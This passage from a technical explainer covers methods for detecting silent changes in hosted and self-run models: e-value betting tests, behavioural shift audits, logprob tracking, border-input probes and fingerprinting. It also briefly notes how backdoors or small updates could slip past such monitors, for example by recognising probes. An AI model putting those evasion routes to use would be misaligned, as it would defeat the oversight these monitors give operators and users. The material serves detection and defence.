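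Li measured the effect with a test that the operator repeats on a rolling window of recent scores after every new score. He calls this the industry's default practice. The test gave a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams on one set of data and 67% on another. In 16 of 60 runs on the first set, it raised the alarm before the change had happened, so some of its apparent successes were accidents.

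### Betting that something has changed

Operators can avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, payment by payment, that the bank's rejection rate has fallen from 2% to 1%. Each payment multiplies her money by its probability at the new rate divided by its probability at the old one. A rejection multiplies it by 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and any other decision multiplies it by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. If the rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

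0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × (0.99/0.98) = 0.01 + 0.99 = 1

so the bet is fair and she can't expect to gain. If the rate really has fallen, her money tends to grow.

Her money is an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. Evidence from successive payments multiplies. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance of her money ever reaching 1/α is at most α if nothing has changed. (If more than 5% of such gamblers reached $20 and stopped there, their winnings alone would bring the average above $1, which is impossible in a fair game.) The bank can therefore check her money after every payment and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

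If she starts betting just as the change happens, then using the hours in the CUSUM table, she has about $4 after the first hour, $8 after the second and $70 after the third, so the alarm comes in the third hour. If she starts 24 normal hours earlier, she has almost nothing left when the change happens, because a typical normal hour cuts her money to about a fifth. She would then need about 32 hours after the change to reach $20.

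CUSUM solves this problem by topping her money up to $1 whenever it falls below that. The sum S is almost exactly the number of times her money has doubled, because each rejection roughly halves it. Taking the maximum with zero corresponds to the top-up. An alarm at h = 10 corresponds to $1,024, and the guarantee of 2^h hours comes from this relationship. But the top-ups weaken the guarantee. CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, and the bank knows only that such alarms are far apart on average. Without top-ups, the betting test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it can be slow to detect a change that comes late. Bettors can also reduce their losses by betting little until the data begin to favour a change.

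Another advantage, according to *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), is that the average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even if they depend on each other. If the e-value is 38 for a change in refusals and 4 for a change in length, the average is 21 and the alarm sounds. With p-values, the operator would have to use a stricter threshold for each test to allow for the number of tests.

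Combining evidence from many samples helps most with small changes. Leshin and colleagues sampled a model's answers every hour and used e-values to combine the comparisons with the baseline. At the first sample after the change, their monitor detected a new model family, a version upgrade, different serving software and a compressed copy of the model. It needed 18 samples to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, evidently because the evidence in any one comparison was too weak.

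### The behavioural shift audit

The gambler had to know what change to bet on. With a language model, the operator usually doesn't know whether the answers will become slightly more toxic on average or much more toxic in a few cases. Richter and colleagues train a small neural network to find the best bet while the test is running. The audit works as follows:

1. Send the same prompt to the baseline model and the current model.
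2. Compute a behaviour score between 0 and 1 for each answer, giving b for the baseline and b′ for the current model.
3. Feed both scores to the network φ, whose output always lies between −½ and ½, and multiply the accumulated evidence by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε.
4. Raise an alarm if the evidence reaches 1/α. Otherwise retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue.

The network learns only from past prompts, so no bet can depend on its own outcome. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most the tolerance ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1. The usual protection against false alarms therefore holds for any change within the tolerance, as well as for no change.

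In the simplest case, φ would give 0.1 to every baseline score and −0.1 to every current one. With no tolerance, each prompt would then multiply the evidence by 1.2, and the evidence would pass 20 after 17 prompts. With ε = 0.076, the multiplier would drop to about 1.11, and the evidence would take 29 prompts to pass 20. Real tests need more prompts because baseline and current scores overlap.

In their first experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during the process. They used prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, scored the answers with Perspective API, and set α to 0.05 and ε to zero. For the Llama model, the audit detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. More heavily altered versions needed fewer prompts. When they compared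 each original with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They also compared the audit with a conventional test repeated after every batch of prompts. The conventional test raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs (2 of 24) for two of the three models, while the audit's highest rate for any model was 4.2% (1 of 24). These counts are so small that Ville's theorem is a better reason to prefer the audit than this experiment is.

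In the second experiment, the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to make five versions of Llama, each trained on a different group of harmless-looking tasks. All five were more toxic on average than the original. The most toxic, which had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was even more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With the tolerance ε set to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings, the audit detected all five versions in every run. Detection became rarer as the researchers raised ε towards each version's estimated distance from the original.

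Choosing the tolerance, ε, is the hardest part. For translation, Richter and colleagues set it to the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. With 8-billion-parameter models, ε was about 0.0072, and when they replaced Llama with Aya, a model built for many languages, the audit nearly always detected the change after 100 prompts. With larger versions of both, the worked examples made a much bigger difference, which raised ε to 0.0604. The audit then found no significant change after 600 prompts, even though the model had been replaced. That tolerance suits someone who cares only about translation quality, but not someone who wants to know whether the model is the same.

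The distances are also hard to estimate. For the more heavily altered versions of Llama, the estimates were still rising when the prompts ran out. A value of ε copied from another setting may therefore give a very different sensitivity.

The audit also needs a baseline. An operator that runs its own model can keep a reference copy, but a customer of a hosted model may have only stored answers once the provider retires the old version. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the audit isn't designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors. It also can't detect behaviour changes that nobody knows how to score, such as subtle deception.

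### When the scorer changes

Many operators get behaviour scores from another language model, called a judge. If the judge's provider updates it, the scores can fall even though the monitored model hasn't changed. To tell a change in the judge from a change in the monitored model, Li uses a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. The judge rescores one of them after every few new items. These answers stay the same, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed.

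One betting test monitors that gap and another monitors the scores of new answers. If the gap test raises an alarm first, or soon enough after the other, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the rule detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and never attributed it to the monitored system. But that mistake was unlikely anyway, because the new judge was more lenient and the test on new answers checked only for falling scores.

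A stricter scoring prompt was a better test because it did lower scores. With the longest waiting period, the rule identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first set and in every run on the second. The monitored system had also got worse in half of these runs, but the rule can't report that until someone has dealt with the judge. The rule also needs enough human-rated answers. When Li simulated a change of judge using 50 of these answers instead of 200, and rescored them a quarter as often, the system test usually triggered first. On the first set, the rule wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of 60 runs.

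On the first set, Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, which is related to CUSUM, after tuning it on streams without changes. It raised few false alarms but detected the lenient judge only 8% of the time, compared with 97% for the betting test.

### Is the change harmful?

All the tests described so far can raise an alarm over a harmless change. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore such changes and raise an alarm only when errors increase significantly. Their test tracks the model's error rate and, like the betting tests, allows continuous checking. But it needs the correct answers for at least some cases, and a bank, for example, may wait months to learn which payments were fraudulent.

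*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to predict how wrong the first one will be when the correct answers are missing. These predictions can be poor, so the method uses them only to separate likely large errors from other cases. Suppose that in old, labelled data the second model correctly flags 8% of all cases as large errors and wrongly flags another 2%. If it later flags 18% of cases, and still wrongly flags no more than 2% of all cases, at least 16% must now have large errors. The test raises an alarm if the increase from 8% to 16% exceeds the statistical margins.

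In experiments with artificial shifts on four datasets, the method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have flagged if it had been given the right answers, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler approach, averaging the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, where the shifts came from real differences between states and years, the method detected 48%, and 2% of its alarms were false.

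The guarantee against false alarms depends on the second model not making more mistakes than before, which nobody can check without the right answers. The method is also a poor defence against manipulation, because the second model uses only the inputs and has learned the original classifier's weaknesses. If an intruder replaced the bank's classifier while customers kept making the same kinds of payment, the second model would flag the same share of cases as before.

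## How can fixed test prompts reveal a changed model?

If an operator sends a model the same probes every time, a lasting change in the answers can't come from a change in what users ask. The operator also doesn't need to choose categories or reweight anything. But the operator learns only how the model responds to those probes, so the choice of probes matters a great deal.

### Choosing the probes

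One approach is to pick test prompts that resemble real use. A shop might send its chatbot fifty common customer questions and check the answers. If the answers change, customers will probably notice too. But a model can give an answer with such a high probability that even a heavily altered version still gives it. Almost any version of any chatbot will say that Paris is the capital of France, so that question is nearly useless for detecting a change.

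The other approach is to pick probes whose answers change easily, whether or not any customer would send them. These can be much cheaper than running a benchmark. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five language models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Cost matters because a monitor has to run often. In August 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. One probe an hour would have reached those servers only about five times in the first 24 days, and the average answer on any one day would hardly have changed.

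### Sensitive samples for classifiers

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) presents probes for a customer who uploads an image classifier to a cloud service and keeps a copy. An intruder might plant a backdoor in the uploaded version, or the cloud company might compress it to save money. Asking the company for a hash of the weights doesn't help, because a dishonest company can report the hash of the original file while running a different one.

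The customer instead looks for images whose predictions react strongly to small changes in the weights. Let f(W, x) be the classifier's output for image x with weights W. If someone changes the weights by a small amount Δw, the output changes by approximately

f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x) ≈ (∂f/∂W) Δw

The customer doesn't know the weight change Δw, but can choose an input x that makes the derivative of the output with respect to the weights large. He et al. define the sensitivity of an image as the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every weight they consider.

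For example, suppose a classifier with a single weight w gives the probability that an input x is a "cat" as 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and someone changes w from 1 to 1.1.

| Input x | Probability at w = 1 | Probability at w = 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.839 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.003 |

The input 5 is a poor probe because the classifier assigns almost all the probability to one class. The input 0 is worse, even though the classifier assigns each class equal probability, because multiplying the weight by zero removes its effect. An input of about 1.5 is close to the best possible.

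To find such images for a real classifier, the customer starts with an ordinary photograph and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the sensitivity. The customer stops when the picture begins to look too different from the original, or after 1,000 steps. Every attack that He and colleagues knew of changed the last layer, so they considered only the weights in that layer.

One image is rarely enough, for the same reason that the input 0 failed. If a neuron outputs zero for an image, the weights that carry its signal onwards don't affect the prediction, so that image can't reveal a small change in them. The customer generates a large batch of images and picks a few that together activate as many neurons as possible, each time adding the image that activates the most new ones. In one example, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

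The table shows how often at least one of the chosen images got a different label from the altered model.

| Alteration | One image | Two images | Five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Weights compressed from 32 bits to 8 | 50.3% | 84.7% | 99.1% |

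Ordinary photographs did far worse. Two of them detected the first stop-sign attack only 10.6% of the time, because the attack was designed not to affect how the model classified other signs. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a later version of the work, reports that detection with its images took up to a thousand times fewer queries than with ordinary ones.

The rates come from choosing the images 10,000 times, apparently with one altered model for each attack. They are good evidence that almost any choice of sensitive images detects these particular alterations, but weaker evidence about untested attacks. In a separate test on a very simple face recogniser, the researchers added random noise to 1% of the weights and detected the change more than 95% of the time.

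He and colleagues also report no false alarms, because their classifiers always gave the same output for the same image. A hosted language model's output can vary for the same prompt because of the rounding differences described in the first section. A probe designed to react to tiny changes in the weights would probably react to rounding errors too. The method also requires the customer to have the weights, which most customers of a hosted language model don't, and to generate new images after every legitimate update.

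### Tracking logprobs

Chauvin and colleagues' method, logprob tracking, needs no weights and hardly any text. The operator sends the prompt "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logprobs that the provider returns for the most likely tokens (usually between 5 and 20 of them). The token itself doesn't matter. The operator repeats the request N times on each of two occasions and averages each token's logprob. If token i averages a_i on the first occasion and b_i on the second, the test statistic is

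S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

where n is the number of different tokens that appeared. If a token is missing from one response, the operator fills the gap with the lowest logprob in that response, since the true value can't be higher.

The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so S is never exactly zero. A permutation test measures how often chance alone would make S as large as the observed value. Suppose four responses on Monday give "yes" logprobs of −0.31, −0.32, −0.30 and −0.33, and four on Tuesday give −0.35, −0.36, −0.35 and −0.37. The averages, −0.315 and −0.3575, differ by 0.0425.

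If nothing has changed between the two days, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" are arbitrary. The operator can therefore pool all eight values, split them into two groups of four in each of the 70 possible ways, and compute the difference each time. Every Tuesday value is lower than every Monday value, so only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped give a difference of 0.0425 or more. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With ten responses in each group there are 184,756 possible splits, and the software tries a random selection of them.

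These averages correspond to the first section's example, in which the probability of "yes" fell from 0.73 to 0.70. Eight responses are enough to detect the fall here, whereas an operator who only counts answers would need thousands.

The permutation test assumes nothing about how the values fluctuate, except that they would be interchangeable if the model hadn't changed. If all of Monday's requests went out at noon and all of Tuesday's at midnight, a difference in server load could produce a low p-value.

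Changes made for other purposes can affect the response to "x" because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, which slightly affects every output. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts and found that the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about 1% better than "x".

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare how well methods detect small changes. It produces 58 slightly altered versions of a language model. Some versions get 1 to 512 extra training steps, each on a single conversation. Others have random noise added to their weights or some of their weights removed. They applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 versions.

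They scored each method by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. One of the two rival methods checked accuracy on 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other, Model Equality Testing, used 25 prompts and compared the text of the 50-token answers.

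| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so it is uncertain whether one is more accurate overall, but their costs do differ. Logprob tracking was also better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions required the removal of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing required the removal of half.

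The $0.14 pays for one request an hour for a year at the paper's prices for GPT-4.1. The benchmark's tests used ten responses from each side, so collecting a full new set at that rate takes ten hours. Ten requests every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

All three methods detected LoRA poorly. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of additional numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues found that one step of LoRA changed the smallest model about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 steps of LoRA changed it about as much as one ordinary step.

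That explains the poor results but also makes them look less worrying. The benchmark used the same very low learning rate (the size of each training step) for both kinds of training. People commonly train LoRA at much higher rates and for longer, so a typical LoRA update should be easier to detect than the ones in TinyChange. An attacker who wanted to go unnoticed could still make a small update.

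### Four months of hosted models

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's, so both sets covered busy and quiet hours. They reported a change only if S exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI and xAI together had one in 9.7 years of combined tracking. The other eight providers, which mostly host open-weight models, had 36 in 33.1 years. Customers might expect the reverse, since anyone can download an open-weight model and check how it should behave.

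No one outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. When the researchers asked about some earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how a provider converted tokens to text, because the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't. Two others were duplicates, in which the free and paid versions of an endpoint changed together.

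The researchers' strict rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it also made the field study far less sensitive than the laboratory tests. An S of 1 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the earlier example would have been more than 20 times too small to count. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often providers make subtle changes.

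Logprob tracking also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. On 24 September 2025, midway through the study, GPT-4.1 requests for fewer than 16 tokens began to fail on OpenRouter, though OpenAI's own API still accepted requests for one. And a change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner, may not alter the first token.

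### Border inputs

Three quarters of those endpoints return only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that text can be almost as informative as logprobs if the operator picks the right prompts. They use border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most likely first token of the response.

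At a low temperature, a tie between two tokens' logits is extremely unstable. Suppose an update raises the logit of token A by 0.1 relative to token B. The table shows how the probability of A changes if the two logits were tied before the update, and if A's was already higher by 1.

| Temperature | Tied before the update | A ahead by 1 before the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 → 0.525 | 0.731 → 0.750 |
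| 0.1 | 0.500 → 0.731 | 0.99995 → 0.99998 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 → 0.99995 | No visible change |

At a temperature of 1, an operator would need thousands of answers to notice either change. At 0.01, the model's answers to the tied prompt go from an even split to A every time, but its answers to the other prompt don't reveal the change.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. How easily an operator can detect a small change depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. With two tokens, it simplifies to

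δ √(p(1 − p)) / T

where δ is the change in the gap between the logits, p is the probability of A before the change and T is the temperature. For a tie, p stays at 0.5 as T falls, so the ratio is δ/(2T) and grows without limit. Cutting the temperature to a tenth makes the ratio ten times as large, so the operator needs about a hundredth as many answers. If A is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T does, and the ratio falls to zero.

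Exact ties are common in practice, even though logits can take so many values that ties should be almost impossible. Computers round the logits, which makes some close values equal. Small numerical errors can also reverse the order of others, as they did with "know" and "have" in the first section. Here, this helps the operator find good probes.

### Why three samples aren't enough

In this method, called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), the operator first sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. The operator then sends each of these prompts, called border inputs, 50 times to record a baseline.

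In the simplest version of the test, the operator later resends a border input a few times and raises an alarm if the set of returned tokens differs from the baseline. This almost never misses a broken tie. For example, if the baseline contains both A and B but the changed model always answers A, the missing B triggers the alarm.

But B can be missing by chance. If the model hasn't changed and each token still has an even chance, three answers are all the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. An operator who ran this test every hour would get about six false alarms a day. With ten answers on each side, the false-alarm rate is at most 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.4%. But ten answers cost more than three, and the rule still works badly when the split is uneven. If A has a 90% chance and B has 10%, three answers agree 73% of the time.

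Chauvin and colleagues therefore collect three answers to each of five border inputs and average a score over the inputs. The score is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. Suppose the baseline is split evenly between A and B. Three identical answers give a score of ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17.

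If all five ties have broken, all five scores and their average are 0.5. If nothing has changed, the average reaches 0.5 only when all five prompts happen to get three identical answers, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. An operator could lower the threshold to 0.43 to also catch changes that break only four of the ties, but the false-alarm rate would rise to about 1.6%. Spreading the 15 answers over five prompts works much better than using them all on one, because a real change usually affects all the prompts, which rarely happens by chance.

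### How well B3IT works

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an AUC of about 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, which the researchers improved by running it at temperature 0, had an AUC of only 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

B3IT costs about the same per request as logprob tracking. Its total is $2.20 rather than $0.14 because it sends 15 requests an hour instead of one.

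An AUC of 0.9 would not be good enough on its own for an hourly alarm, because one time in ten an unchanged model scores higher than a changed one. To avoid false alarms on real services, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the average score stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long.

They searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 102 endpoints (78%) and the five the method requires on 91. One endpoint had 206 border inputs among 1,000 prompts, while others had none among 2,000. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see its first token. They also excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the 78% describes cheap models and may not hold for the most capable ones.

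In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study, but the two studies covered different endpoints and used different rules for counting a change.

One of the eight changes has independent confirmation. On 29 January 2026, according to its public changelog, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two more changes affected a DeepSeek model on other providers around the time Together AI replaced its own copy with a newer version. The researchers suggest those providers may have made a similar swap. Nobody has confirmed the other five.

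An operator has to find new border inputs after each change, because they are specific to one version of one model. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another were 2.4 times as high when both endpoints served the same model, but only 1.07 times as high when they served different models. The search costs less than half a cent per endpoint, so repeating it is a small inconvenience. However, an operator can't use the same border inputs to compare two different models.

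### Stability Monitor

Leshin and colleagues use the same prompts for every endpoint. Their system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 short requests every few hours, each for a few tokens of output. It sends each prompt many times and converts the answers into embeddings. They call the full set of embeddings a fingerprint.

To compare two fingerprints, the system computes the energy distance between the old and new answers to each prompt, then adds up the distances. Comparing each prompt separately detects changes that the system would miss if it pooled all the answers. Suppose a model used to answer "yes" to one question and "no" to another, and an update reversed both. The pool would contain one "yes" and one "no" both times, so the system would report no difference.

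A permutation test then turns the total into a p-value by shuffling the old and new answers to each prompt. The system combines the p-values from successive fingerprints using e-values. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

In the controlled tests described in the last section, each change triggered only one alarm. The system detected every change at once except the small drop in temperature, which took 14,400 requests. Logprob tracking and B3IT might not detect that drop at all, because logprobs describe the probabilities before the temperature is applied and B3IT always requests a temperature of 0. But Leshin and colleagues don't report AUCs or false-alarm rates, so it's hard to tell how their system compares on smaller changes to the weights. Three of the four main authors work for Project VAIL, the company that runs the system.

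### One model, several providers

Because the prompts never change, Stability Monitor can compare providers that offer the same model. Leshin and colleagues did this with Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Over two days in November 2025, each provider's fingerprints were closer to each other than to any other provider's. The differences were consistent enough to identify the provider from its answers.

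They also compute the distance between each provider's answers and the combined answers of all the others, then divide it by the median distance. If five providers have distances of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, the median is 3 and the last provider's ratio is 3. A high ratio identifies an outlier but doesn't prove that the outlier is at fault, since the other four might share the same mistake. If all five distances changed by the same proportion, the ratios would stay the same.

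Stability over time varied just as much. That November, Moonshot's own endpoint triggered no alarms, while nearly every fingerprint from the provider DeepInfra triggered one. DeepInfra seems unlikely to have been changing the model every few hours. Spreading requests over several kinds of hardware could produce the same pattern, because each fingerprint would contain a different mixture of their outputs. Leshin and colleagues accept that a change can be hard to distinguish from constant instability. Either is a reason for a customer who needs consistent answers to choose another provider.

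In December 2025 the system reported a change at a provider called Parasail, whose staff confirmed that a machine had failed and they had moved to a different hardware supplier.

### Choosing a method

The four methods differ mainly in what access they need and what the operator learns from an alarm.

| Method | Access needed | Requests per check | Smallest change detected in tests | What an alarm means |
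|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | The original weights | Up to 10 | A backdoor or 8-bit compression | The deployed classifier differs from the customer's copy |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 1, averaged over time | One step of fine-tuning | The probabilities of the first token have moved |
| B3IT | Text at temperature 0 | 15 | One step of fine-tuning, less reliably | Near-ties have broken |
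| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 | Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 | Short answers have a different distribution |

Leshin and colleagues don't give a price for their 800 requests. If each request used 15 input tokens and 5 output tokens, a fingerprint would cost about 8 cents at the prices in the logprob study. Running one every four hours would cost about $180 a year.

A customer whose provider returns logprobs should probably start with logprob tracking, because it is the cheapest method and needs no search for good prompts. If the provider doesn't return logprobs, B3IT is the natural substitute. Stability Monitor has better prompts for comparing providers and uses more of each answer than the first token.

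All these methods can miss a change if the provider handles some requests differently from others. If a service sends long questions to one model and short ones to another, the probe "x" will always go to the second, so a change to the first goes unnoticed. A change also goes unnoticed if the provider recognises the probes and answers them from an unchanged copy of the model. Varied probes that look like real requests make both problems less likely, but they cost more.

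### What if the change is harmless?

A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect changes that no customer would notice. The answers from Parasail's new hardware may well have been just as good as before. If most alarms come from changes like this, people will start to ignore them.

An operator who made the test ignore small changes to the weights would lose protection against attacks in which such changes have a large effect on behaviour. In the stop-sign attacks, the altered classifier still recognised the other signs, and tests with ordinary images usually missed the damage. The sensitive images revealed it, even without containing the attacker's target, because the classifier's outputs on them changed when the weights did.

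Waiting to see whether a change lasts also delays any warning. B3IT's four-day rule suits a study of how often providers change their models, but it would have been far too slow to catch Grok's remarks about South Africa, which lasted a few hours. GPT-4o's flattering update lasted only about five days.

A better solution is to use a cheap, sensitive probe to decide when to run an expensive, relevant one. Chauvin and colleagues recommend logprob tracking as the cheap probe. Suppose an operator depends on 20 endpoints and each changes 0.86 times a year, as in their field study. The operator would get about 17 alarms a year, or one every three weeks. Running the 100 algebra questions after each alarm, at about 75 cents for a full comparison, would cost $13 a year. Running them on all 20 endpoints every hour would cost more than $6,000.

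The second set of probes should come from the operator's own use, such as the shop's fifty customer questions, with a baseline recorded in advance. If those answers haven't changed after an alarm, the operator can record a new baseline and carry on, but can't rule out a change that affects only other questions.

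## How can an operator compare its own environments?

An operator that runs its own model usually has several copies of it. One runs in staging, a private version of the service for testing changes, and others run in production, the live service, often in several regions and on several kinds of chip. The operator chose the weights, prompts and settings, so it knows which copies should behave alike. It can also send the same request to two copies at once, so a change in what users ask can't explain a difference in the answers.

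### Shadow deployment, canary deployment and replay

In a shadow deployment, the old and new versions of a model receive the same requests, but users get only the old version's answers. The operator stores both answers and compares them. This tests a risky change on real traffic without exposing users to it, but requires generating two answers per request. The operator also has to prevent the shadow copy from taking real actions. If the model is an agent that books flights, the shadow copy needs a dummy booking system, or it will book customers a second ticket. Because each user replies to the old version's answer, the operator can't learn how a conversation with the new version would have gone.

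In a canary deployment, a small share of users, perhaps 1%, gets the new version's answers. The operator can then see whether those users complain, rephrase their questions or give up. Some will also have long or interrupted sessions, where a fault like Claude Code's 2026 memory bug would appear. But any harm falls on those users, and a small canary can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one request in 500 and the canary handles 1,000 requests, there is about a 14% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them is affected. The operator should pick the users at random, because a canary that serves only employees, or only one country, may differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to the model.

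An operator can replay logged requests at any time and with any version of the model, including the requests that caused an earlier incident. The replayed request has to match the original exactly, and differences are easy to miss. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models on three types of Nvidia chip. One model's prompt template inserts the current date, so runs on different days used different prompts. As a result, up to 37.6% of the answers differed between chips in comparisons that showed no differences when the dates matched. An operator who didn't know about the date would have attributed these differences to the hardware.

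| Method | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | The new version mishandles real requests or fails under real load | Trouble that starts when users respond to the new answers |
| Canary deployment | Trouble that builds up over a session, or that users notice | Rare or slight faults, because few requests reach the new version |
| Replay | Answers to old requests have changed | Faults that depend on load, routing or new kinds of request |

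Shadow and replay requests should also pass through the normal router, or they will miss routing faults like Anthropic's in 2025.

### Pairing the answers

Suppose an operator sends the same 1,000 prompts to staging and production. Staging answers 926 correctly and production answers 900.

| | Production right | Production wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staging right | 888 | 38 |
| Staging wrong | 12 | 62 |

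Under McNemar's test, the 50 prompts on which the environments disagree should split about evenly if the environments are equally good. The test measures how far they depart from an even split, in standard deviations:

z = (38 − 12) / √(38 + 12) = 3.7

An operator who had only the two totals would have to use an unpaired test. The pooled success rate is 91.3%, so

z = (0.926 − 0.900) / √(2 × 0.913 × 0.087 / 1,000) = 2.1

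If the environments did not differ, chance would produce a z of 3.7 or more, in either direction, about once in 4,000 comparisons, and a z of 2.1 or more about once in 25. The unpaired test is weaker because it allows for one environment having received harder prompts, which can't have happened here. It would need about 3,200 prompts per environment to reach 3.7.

Shadow deployment and replay both produce pairs of answers to the same prompt, but a canary doesn't, because each user gets an answer from only one version. The test works for any yes-or-no behaviour score, such as whether the model refused, so the operator doesn't need to know the right answers. The operator does need a record of the score for each prompt. For this reason, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) recommend in *The Silent Hyperparameter* that researchers publish scores for each question alongside the averages.

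If the 50 disagreements had split 25 to 25, z would be zero, so the operator should also compare the total with the usual total between two healthy copies. If two production servers normally disagree on about 20 prompts in 1,000, 50 is suspicious however they split.

### Splitting by server

Suppose twenty servers share traffic equally, and each gives a bad answer to 2% of requests. If a fault raises that rate to 12% on one server, the fleet-wide average rises only to (19 × 2% + 12%)/20 = 2.5%.

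If each server has handled 50 requests, the fleet's expected number of errors has risen from 20 to 25. A healthy fleet would make 25 or more errors in about 15% of such samples, so the operator would have no reason to worry. On the faulty server, the expected number has risen from one to six. A healthy server would make six or more errors about once in 2,000 samples. Since the operator is checking twenty servers, the chance that at least one healthy server reaches six is about 1%, which is still low enough to justify an alarm.

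The operator should also keep monitoring the fleet average. If every server's error rate rose from 2% to 3%, the expected number of errors per server would go from 1 to 1.5, which nobody would notice. The expected total across the fleet would go from 20 to 30, a number that a healthy fleet would reach in only about 2% of samples.

The same arithmetic applies to regions, chip types, software versions and routes. But regions often have different users, so the operator should send identical prompts to every region.

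For free text, an operator could use the ratio that Leshin and colleagues apply to providers to look for outlying servers. They point out that an update reaching providers at different times would look like a series of outliers. A gradual release across the operator's own servers would have the same effect, so the operator should compare only servers that are meant to run the same version.

### How much can healthy environments differ?

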